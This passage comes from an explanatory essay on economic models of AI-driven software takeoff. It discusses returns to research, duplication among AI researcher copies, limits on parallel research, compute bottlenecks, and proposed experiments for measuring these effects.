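−(λ − β) × c × k^λ

This rate is constant, so the quantity falls in a straight line. It reaches zero, where *A* is infinite, after

time to blow-up = 1 / ((λ − β) × g)

where *g* is the growth rate at the start. Nobody expects infinitely good software. Ord treats the blow-up date as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before then. A more useful milestone is the point when software improves ten times as fast as at the start, which comes after nine-tenths of the time to blow-up.

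The table shows results for illustrative values of β = 0.5 and *g* = 1 a year, so software initially improves about 2.7-fold a year.

| λ | Effect of doubling the researchers | Time to blow-up | Time until growth is 10 times faster | Total software improvement by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.00 times the progress | 2 years | 1.8 years | 100-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.62 times | 5 years | 4.5 years | 100,000-fold |
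| 0.6 | 1.52 times | 10 years | 9 years | 10 billion-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | Never (steady exponential growth) | Never | – |
| 0.4 | 1.32 times | Never (growth slows) | Never | – |

Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.6 doubles the wait, and lowering it to 0.5 removes the explosion. When the margin between λ and β is narrow, the algorithms also have to improve enormously before growth becomes much faster, as the last column shows. Chan and colleagues point out that *r* must eventually fall below 1 because computers have physical limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are, but a tenfold acceleration that needs a 10-billion-fold improvement is much more likely to run into them than one that needs a 100-fold improvement.

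This sensitivity also makes the mean a misleading forecast. Suppose *g* is 1 and λ − β is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.4. The median time to blow-up is then 5 years, but there is a 10% chance that it exceeds 25 years and a 1% chance that it exceeds 250. The mean is infinite, even though blow-up is certain. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for a version of the model in which discoveries arrive at random times. A forecaster who is unsure whether λ exceeds β by much should therefore give a median or a range.

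### Duplication inside and between companies

Rival companies duplicate work because they keep many of their best results secret, so each has to rediscover what the others already know. Suppose five companies each employed a fifth of the industry's researchers and learned nothing from each other. With λ at 0.7, each would progress about 32% as fast as a single company that employed all the researchers. Researchers split among rivals may therefore achieve much less than their total number would suggest.

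AI copies could share results more completely than people can. A company can give every copy the same records of past experiments and immediately share any copy's useful findings with the rest. Copies would then be less likely to repeat work because they didn't know it had been done, but this wouldn't reduce secrecy between companies. Copies of one model also tend to approach a problem in the same way. For example, Carlini's agents all fixed the same bug even though they shared a code base.

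Rivalry between companies, unlike duplication inside one, can lower *c*, the overall pace, without changing λ. If the number of companies stays the same and each doubles its AI workforce, the proportion of work that overlaps between them need not change. Forecasters usually estimate the initial growth rate *g* from recent progress, which today's secrecy has already slowed, so they should not subtract that effect again. Rivalry would lower λ only if extra researchers mostly joined new companies. During a takeoff, most of the added researchers would probably be AI copies inside existing companies, so λ would depend on how well each company can divide its research.

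### What the estimates say

Chan and colleagues base their main calculation on a 2025 study by Ho and Whitfill, who estimated the returns to research in three areas of AI. Their estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. Better algorithms currently double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software would improve more than ten times as fast as it does today.

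Li and colleagues put the same values into the blow-up formula and get 16.7 months. If 4.5 months is the length of the first doubling instead of a measure of the starting pace, blow-up comes after 19 months. They use the figures only as an illustration and say that the figures are not a forecast.

Tadepalli collected other estimates of *r*. The last column of the table converts each central estimate into a time to blow-up, assuming β is 1 and software initially doubles every 4.5 months.

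| Study | Data | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Time to blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 7 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 2.1 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 2.7 years |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running and training models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 7.7 years |
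| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Never |

Of these ranges, only the one for language models lies entirely above 1. The range for the third area that Ho and Whitfill studied is 0.38 to 2.71, which is even wider than the range for vision.

The average λ of 1.40 is also hard to believe. Both Ord and Tadepalli restrict λ to at most 1, since duplication can only reduce what extra researchers add. A value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. More likely, computing power grew alongside the number of researchers and its effect was counted as theirs, although large fields may gain something from specialisation. Chan and colleagues warn that this miscounting would make *r* too high. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains only when developers train it with a lot of compute,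 so researchers with a fixed stock of chips might have got much less from inventing it.

The count of researchers is unreliable too. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in a field. This leaves out contributors from neighbouring fields, and the estimate will be wrong if their numbers grew at a different rate. Most studies also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently they can run one. Most estimates of *r* could be too low because they ignore improvements that developers make after the initial training, such as better use of tools, and don't account for AI researchers becoming more able as well as more numerous.

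### Why duplication is hard to measure

These studies say more about *r* than about λ, because duplicated work and harder ideas leave the same trace in the historical record. In both cases, a growing number of researchers produces less progress than their numbers would suggest. When researchers and software quality both grow at steady rates, the equation implies that

λ × growth rate of researchers = β × growth rate of software quality

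The record therefore gives the ratio of λ to β but neither value separately. If the number of researchers and the quality of software both triple every year, *r* is 1, and λ = β = 1 and λ = β = 0.1 fit the data equally well.

How a model counts researchers working at once matters when the workforce grows suddenly. Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one developer could run. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if the company used all of that capacity for research. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers, so their research workforce could plausibly grow at least 1,000-fold if AI reaches expert level at today's running costs.

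The next table shows how much a sudden 1,000-fold increase in researchers would change the result, with *r* still at 1.4 and the initial growth rate still at 1 a year.

| λ | β | Time to blow-up without the increase | Immediate speed-up from 1,000 times as many researchers | Time to blow-up with the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 3.5 years | 1,000 times | 1.3 days |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 5 years | 126 times | 2 weeks |
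| 0.35 | 0.25 | 10 years | 11 times | 11 months |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 35 years | 2 times | 18 years |

All four rows fit the same steady historical trend, but their values range from days to decades. The 17-month calculation starts from the present pace of progress, so it leaves out any such jump.

The top rows are too extreme to take literally. Economists have tested the equation mainly on growth of a few percent a year, and the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to increase 100-fold. Chan and colleagues doubt that the equation still holds for extremely large amounts of research labour, and they cite Trammell, who argues that only a limited amount of research effort can be useful at one time.

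Measuring λ directly would require an abrupt change in the number of researchers while everything else stays the same. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI companies could randomly assign different amounts of labour and experimental compute to their teams. This would be cheaper with AI labour than with people. A still cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers and the same compute. Their answers would be guesses, but they would be more direct evidence about λ than the historical record.

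### A test on Davidson's forecast

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy includes a computer model with equations of the same family. Its default λ is 0.7. One reviewer thought that researchers get in each other's way much more than this implies, and lowered λ to 0.1 while leaving the model's other "best guess" settings unchanged. This moved the date when AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks from 2040 to 2045.

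A commenter who tried the same change found a smaller delay of 2 years on the model's aggressive settings and 3 years on the commenter's own preferred ones. The reviewer agreed that the delay depends on the other settings. The aggressive settings reach full automation in 2027 when λ is 0.7, which leaves little time for the penalty to build up. Conservative settings make the delay longer than five years.

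Five years is a modest delay given how much the change in λ slows research. Ten times as many researchers make progress 5 times as fast when λ is 0.7, but only 1.26 times as fast when it is 0.1. The delay is limited because research is only one source of growth in Davidson's model. Developers also spend more on each training run, which increases effective compute without any new discoveries. In a simplified version with no help from AI, effective compute grows about 5-fold a year at first and 2.5-fold later, and takeoff takes 8 years. In the full model, which has more bottlenecks, takeoff takes 12 years without AI's help and 5 years when AI automates part of the work.

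The test measures only the date of full automation, so it does not show how much of the delay comes before takeoff begins and how much comes from a slower takeoff. It also lowers λ without changing β, which alters the model's account of past progress as well as its forecast. In the standard equation, cutting λ to a seventh would cut steady progress to a seventh, which would no longer match the historical record. Adjusting β to restore the match would probably shorten the delay.

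The same change has a much larger effect when the chips are fixed. With β at 0.5, a λ of 0.7 gives an explosion and a λ of 0.1 gives growth that soon fades.

Explosive growth is easier to reach when a model also lets other parts of the economy grow. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add two further kinds of feedback: discoveries in one field help researchers in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, growth became explosive within six years after AI had automated all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. An *r* below 1 for software alone would therefore not rule out an explosion, although an explosion that depended on new hardware would have to wait for factories.

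### More researchers or better ones

In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The same objection applies to large numbers of weak AI copies.

Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of compute does on those tasks. An explosion requires both, because if only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster but progress is still limited by how fast humans do the rest. Improving capability alone spreads the same number of AI workers over more tasks.

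Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*. Efficiency has been growing at about 0.92 a year and research staff at about 0.86, which gives an *r* for efficiency of 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. Tadepalli measures capability by the length of task that AI can complete half the time, using METR's measurements. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software. If long research tasks are distributed like those in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs a human. The resulting *r* for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold.

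In simulations that varied all these inputs, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence. The model also ignores the compute that researchers need for experiments. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, which makes that finding more robust. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

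The return of 1.07 is proportional to λ, so if extra duplication made λ just 7% lower in a huge AI workforce than in the human workforce in the historical data, the return would fall to 1 and progress would stop accelerating.

### Whether the feedback already sustains itself

All of these calculations concern a future in which AI does most or all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's present contribution is already enough for progress to keep accelerating without more compute or people. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and they multiply three quantities:

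returns to research × extra research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

The first quantity, *r*, is set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year. The third is about 6.5, so a 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms adds 6.5 points, where one point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. The condition therefore holds if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

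The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and engineers at Anthropic have since estimated that Claude makes them 4 times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point, about three-fifths of what the condition requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be only 2% to 4% per point.

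The 15% threshold is uncertain because it depends on *r*. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold a year for all kinds of improvement together. If research inputs triple each year, these figures imply an *r* between 0.4 and 2.1, and the threshold could be anywhere from 42% down to 7%. With a 7% threshold, the engineers' estimate would be high enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but the survey's would still be too low.

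An average over 16 points also hides any recent change, and the feedback seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions with Claude's, and Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the 2025 models.

These results are compatible with the 17-month calculation, which begins only once AI has automated all the research. From then on, every improvement in efficiency proportionally increases the number of AI researchers. Today, people still do part of the work, so a better model adds less.

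### The time it takes to build the next model

The standard equation assumes that AI researchers benefit from each improvement immediately. In practice, a company may have to train a new model first, which can take three months or more. Ord calls the length of one round of the feedback loop the "generation time", and shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

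Growth can still be very fast when improvements take a fixed time to reach the AI researchers. Li and colleagues show that the logarithm of software quality is eventually multiplied by about *r* during each delay. If *r* is 1.39 and the delay is three months, a total improvement of 10-fold would become roughly 25-fold after three months and 80-fold after six. This growth is faster than exponential, but it does not reach infinity in a finite time.

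In the 17-month calculation, such a delay would matter by the third doubling, which takes 2.6 months, less than the training run. The first two doublings take about eight months together. Developers can avoid some of the wait by improving a model they have already trained or making it cheaper to run. More efficient training could also shorten the runs.

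## Whether parallel research has a ceiling

Waiting for the next model is one reason progress might not accelerate as smoothly as the standard equation implies. Trammell objects more broadly to treating the exponent, λ, as constant. If λ stays the same however many researchers there are, enough of them could make any amount of progress in any length of time, however short. With λ at 0.7, for instance, 5.5 million times as many researchers as today would make a year's progress in ten minutes.

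Trammell compares this to a factory that wants to build robots faster. Its engineers have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds, before the factory becomes more productive. No number of engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes. Ho and Whitfill (2025) similarly argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even an infinite number of Alec Radfords couldn't make infinite AI progress in five minutes.

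Nobody expects the research workforce to grow 5.5 million-fold soon, but smaller increases cause the same problem. Chan and colleagues thought a 1,000-fold increase was plausible. With λ at 0.7, that increase would fit a year of progress into three days, even though a single large training run takes months.

### A ceiling that better tools can raise

Trammell's alternative adds a second input, which he calls parallelisation technology, meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator would let the factory's engineers test many changes at once, and software for managing teams of agents lets a project use more AI researchers. Useful research effort is then either the effort available or the effort that present tools can put to use, whichever is smaller.

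Trammell thinks that these tools have usually improved fast enough for a shortage of researchers to be the tighter limit. This could change if AI multiplies the number of researchers within months. He distinguishes three cases:

1. If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the ceiling makes no difference.
2. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later.
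3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

A simplified version, which is not Trammell's own model, shows how much this could matter. Suppose that software quality *A* starts at 1, and that the ceiling on useful effort rises as *A*^φ. The growth equation becomes

dA/dt = g × A^(1−β) × (the smaller of A and A^φ)^λ

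where *g* is the initial growth rate. If φ is below 1, the ceiling limits research from the start, and growth explodes only if λφ is greater than β. The time to blow-up is then 1/((λφ − β) × *g*). The table uses λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 and *g* = 1 a year.

| φ | Time to blow-up | Software improvement before growth is 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 5 years | 100,000-fold |
| 0.9 | 7.7 years | 50 million-fold |
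| 0.8 | 17 years | 5 × 10^16-fold |
| 0.71 | Never (steady exponential growth) | – |
| 0.6 | Never (growth slows) | – |

If φ is 0.8, software would probably reach physical limits before it improved enough for growth to become ten times faster. With the same φ, the 17 months calculated by Chan and colleagues would become about five years.

Ord also considers an intermediate case, in which each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the total number of researchers. Software quality then grows faster than exponentially but does not become infinite in finite time.

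The ceiling's height when AI takes over research matters, and so does how quickly the ceiling rises. For example, automation could suddenly provide 1,000 times as many researchers when existing tools can support only some of the additional ones.

| Effort that tools can absorb (today's effort = 1) | Immediate speed-up | Time to blow-up if φ = 1 | Time to blow-up if φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 5 years | 17 years |
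| 10 | 5 times | 1 year | 3.3 years |
| 100 | 25 times | 2.4 months | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 126 times | 2 weeks | 7 weeks |

A high ceiling could therefore allow a fast takeoff even if the ceiling rose slowly afterwards. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably cause a technological explosion, but he argues that historical growth rates alone cannot establish this or give its date. If software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, progress on a fixed stock of chips will not explode in his model either. If software has improved faster, the outcome also depends on the ceiling, which hardly anyone has studied.

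### Experiments that depend on earlier experiments

Trammell's two reasons for a ceiling are that experiments take time and that researchers have to coordinate. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on when a crash programme could produce human-level AI, sets out similar conditions for money to speed up a project. A project can use large resources well if it has several approaches to try at once and gets results quickly. Money helps much less if each problem depends on solving the one before, or if a test inherently takes a long time.

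A developer could not realistically get enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell points out that a model with 10 trillion weights has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings even if each weight is a single bit. With today's technology, storing them all would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

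The same problem occurs in a milder form in smaller searches. Suppose a laboratory tests ten changes to its training method, keeps the best one, and then tests ten more on top of it. Three such rounds take 30 experiments. To do all three at once, the laboratory would have to try every combination, which takes 1,000 experiments. It would finish in a third of the time but use 33 times as much compute. Six rounds at once would take a million experiments instead of 60. But if the changes worked independently of each other, the laboratory could test them all at the same time and combine the best ones. The amount of serial work therefore depends on how strongly discoveries interact.

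Most training runs are far longer than their minimum length, so a laboratory can usually get a result sooner by giving an experiment more chips. Trammell's view that only better technology can shorten a series of experiments is therefore too strict at present.

This is where the location of the chips affects takeoff. Imagine a developer with 100,000 chips that wants to run 100 experiments, each of which takes 10 days on 1,000 chips. If experiments lose no efficiency when they use more chips, the developer can finish all of them in 10 days in any of these ways:

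| Arrangement | Experiments at once | Time for each | Successive rounds in 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips for each experiment | 100 | 10 days | 1 |
| Ten unconnected sites, with one experiment on each | 10 | 1 day | 10 |
| All chips joined for each experiment | 1 | 2.4 hours | 100 |

The total computation is the same, but in the last arrangement the experiments run one after another, so each can build on all the earlier ones. A developer with scattered, unconnected machines has to run more experiments side by side and learns less from each round. Real experiments, especially small ones, lose efficiency as they spread over more chips, so the best choice would be between the extremes. Much faster AI researchers might be able to plan a new experiment every 2.4 hours, which human researchers could hardly do.

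### Coordinating a million copies

Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results, spread out across promising directions and combine their discoveries. Trammell accepts that AI copies may find this much easier than people do, because they can share weights and records from the start. He expects a large but limited one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. Raising the ceiling further is itself a research problem, subject to the same limits.

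Copies that start out the same also tend to have the same ideas. A commenter on the forum post *Rebooting the singularity* objected that a new employee brings different training and a different background, whereas each extra AI is an identical clone. Trammell agrees that this is a severe limitation today, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did. But neural networks are much easier to alter than brains, so with further training, AI teams could eventually become more varied than human ones. They would then lose some of the benefit of identical copies, because researchers who think differently may take longer to understand each other.

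AI could also speed up research without adding researchers. A model with better judgement about which experiments to run gets more from each one, and a ceiling on the number of researchers does not limit that gain. Tom Davidson's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the typical one. With λ at 0.7, a company would need 13 times as many researchers to get the same increase. These are guesses from a small survey, but they suggest that Trammell's ceiling applies to only part of the gain from automation.

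### What 330,000 researchers can do in a month

A discussion between a reader of *AI 2027* and one of its forecasters shows how much the treatment of parallel work can change a forecast. In October 2027 of the scenario, the leading company has 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher, each thinking 57 times faster than a person. In one month they do

330,000 × 57 ÷ 12 ≈ 1.6 million person-years of work

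A team of 100 people would need nearly 16,000 years to do this much work. The reader asked why inventing superintelligence should take so much effort.

The forecaster replied that the figure depends on the penalty for working in parallel. There are 3,300 times as many copies as members of the team, but they may not accomplish as much as a team that thinks 3,300 times faster. If the extra numbers are equivalent to only a 50-fold increase in speed, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.48, the month gives the team about 240 years of work. The next table applies other penalties to the number of copies while counting their speed in full.

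| Value of extra copies | Years of work by a team of 100 |
|---|---|
| Full value (λ = 1) | 15,700 |
| λ = 0.7 | 1,400 |
| λ = 0.48 | 240 |
| No value beyond the first 100 copies | 4.75 |

With λ at 0.7, a model that treats one researcher working 57 times faster as equal to 57 ordinary researchers would reduce the 1,400 years to about 410. Such a model undervalues speed, because working faster shortens serial work even when adding copies cannot.

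The penalty matters only if a lot of research remains. The forecaster thought the step from the first importantly useful AI to superintelligence would take at least thousands of person-years, and probably many more, after allowing for parallel work and shortages of compute. The reader expected a new kind of AI to replace language models, after which dozens or hundreds of person-years might be enough. In that case, even the amount of work in the last row of the table would be enough, since 4.75 years of work by 100 people is 475 person-years.

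Speed helps less when researchers have to wait for results. At 57 times human speed, waiting a day for an experiment is like a person waiting 57 days, and waiting three months for a training run is like waiting 14 years. The forecaster also acknowledged that the company would have only one month's worth of compute, however many years of thinking it fitted into that month. The researchers would have to spend much of their effort choosing and improving experiments, or doing theoretical work that needed few of them.

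### Running out of compute for experiments

A shortage of chips is a separate limit from Trammell's ceiling. Even if researchers coordinated perfectly and every experiment finished instantly, they could run only as many as their chips allowed. Economists often model this kind of limit with the following formula, here with equal weights for compute and labour:

speed of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

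All three quantities equal 1 today. ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, even unlimited labour can raise the speed of progress only to 2^(−1/ρ) times today's. Other writers use the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). The ceiling exists when σ is below 1.

| ρ | σ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with 100,000 times the labour | Maximum speed |
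|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 316 | No limit |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Epoch AI once used an estimate from American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of −0.4, to argue that a software explosion could end before efficiency improved tenfold. Estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15.

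Davidson thinks these figures exaggerate the problem for AI research. Economists typically measure what happens when the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Their data cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers cleverer or faster. Firms also find new ways to use an abundant input over longer periods, and fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, or look for improvements that need little compute.

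He concludes that ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, so a shortage of compute would have little effect until late in an explosion. This estimate depends partly on his judgement that a maximum speed below 10 times today's is implausible, which he bases on conversations with AI researchers, not measurements. The shortage would also matter earlier than he suggests, because with 1,000 times as much labour, progress is already three times slower at ρ = −0.2 than at ρ = 0.

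Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion despite the shortage of compute at 10% to 40%. An explosion here means that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

Even a ρ of 0 might not keep the returns to research above the threshold of 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at the leading companies. If ρ is 0 and the number of chips is fixed, only the remaining third of research input grows as AI researchers multiply, so the returns to research fall to a third of the usual estimate. Their highest estimate, 1.89 for language models, would fall to 0.63.

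However, better algorithms may also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs would then grow together, and the threefold reduction would disappear. This depends on whether researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size or need larger ones as the best models improve.

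### Can labour replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years. If companies respond by using much more compute per employee, the two inputs are good substitutes. The size of the response gives σ:

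growth in compute per employee = σ × growth in (wages ÷ price of compute)

where the growth rates are logarithmic.

Whitfill and Wu's first version gives a σ of 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses six times as much compute per employee. With that σ, labour could replace compute, and a software explosion would be possible if λ was greater than β. The second version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models, instead of raw compute. Its σ is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0. Adding researchers would then achieve nothing without more of these experiments, and progress would explode only if ideas became easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

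Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year. They lacked separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this effectively assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which is a serious weakness in the second version.

The first version has a different weakness, which is that σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when the price of compute is adjusted. Whitfill and Wu describe their test results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, which makes labour and compute complements. Its standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could easily be 1. Whitfill explained in a forum comment that an adjustment may be necessary because better algorithms let each unit of compute do more, so the original calculation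 understated how quickly compute was becoming cheaper.

### How large experiments have to be

Davidson argues from history that near-frontier experiments are not essential to progress. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments possible near that size has fallen. If progress depended on these experiments, it should have slowed.

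Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, replies that small experiments now use far more compute than most researchers could get a few years ago. Experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s are small compared with a leading company's largest run, but they may be large enough to show the value of ideas that look useless at a smaller scale.

Josephson's team reviewed past improvements and tested several on a language model with 165 million weights. Three that work at any size gave a combined benefit equal to 3.5 times as much compute. The transformer's benefit equals 10 to 50 times as much compute, but only in large models. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, seemed unimportant when researchers introduced it in 2019 but became useful as models grew. Josephson estimates that scale-dependent improvements account for perhaps 99% of the total gain.

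That percentage is less informative than it sounds because nearly all the scale-dependent improvements the team found were the transformer or its derivatives. The study also left out reinforcement learning and methods that improve a model's answers after training. The study still suggests that a laboratory with clever researchers and few chips could miss some of the most valuable discoveries.

DeepSeek-V3 shows that developers can do a lot with limited hardware. DeepSeek trained it in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 31 million on more powerful chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. But the most helpful methods work best in large models, so DeepSeek's success does not show that researchers could have discovered them in tiny experiments.

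Mid-sized experiments do not require one huge cluster. An experiment using 1% of Colossus 2's capacity, for instance, would need about 15,000 H100s, far fewer than many single sites contain. A company with several data centres could run different experiments at each one and exchange only the results. It would need to link its sites only to test an idea at the full size of its largest model, or to finish a particular experiment sooner.

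### How researchers could measure the ceiling

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and measuring their progress. One suitable problem is training NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible, which programmers already compete to do. Because every group would start from the same program and have the same amount of time, the test could separate the penalty for working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

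With a constant λ, each doubling of the group would raise progress by the same percentage at any group size. If there were a ceiling, extra agents would add almost nothing beyond some size. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast the ceiling rises, which φ represents in the simplified model. The result would also depend on how experimenters divided compute. If the total were fixed, each agent in a larger group could run fewer experiments, and adding agents might stop raising progress because of a lack of chips rather than poor coordination.

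The closest published result is in *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), which describes a leaderless team of nine agents, three that propose experiments and six that run them. The agents criticise each other's proposals before using any compute, keep a shared record of failures, and form new groups when a line of research stops producing results. On nanochat, another project for training a small language model, the team reached a given quality in 34 experiments, while a single agent using the same underlying model needed 65. When both started from a version the team had already improved, the team found seven more improvements and the single agent found none in 100 experiments.

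This is encouraging for parallel research, since one might expect agents running experiments side by side to waste more of them. If all six experimenters worked at once, 34 experiments would take about six rounds instead of 65 successive steps. But Gao and colleagues compared one agent with only one size of team, so their result can't be used to locate a ceiling. They matched the compute for experiments, but the team may have used more compute to think about each one. The advantage was also less clear on 24 biomedical tasks, where the team beat an average of 74% of human entries and the single agent beat 66%, with standard errors of 6 to 7 percentage points.

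Trammell's longer paper suggests another approach, which is to study past improvements to NanoGPT. If most of them work without the earlier ones, researchers could have found them at the same time. If they help only in combination, researchers probably had to find them in order.

Much of the material for such a study exists. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce 19 successive NanoGPT records. It compared four models with different hints and search methods in 6,840 runs averaging about 10 hours each. Researchers could use the same programs to test the improvements separately and together to find out which depend on others, though the benchmark wasn't designed for that.

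Either approach would probably underestimate the delays in frontier research. The benchmark allowed at most an hour for each attempt at training NanoGPT, so agents could run many rounds a day. Researchers working on the largest models may wait weeks for one result. Agents that coordinated well on NanoGPT could therefore still spend most of a takeoff waiting for experiments.
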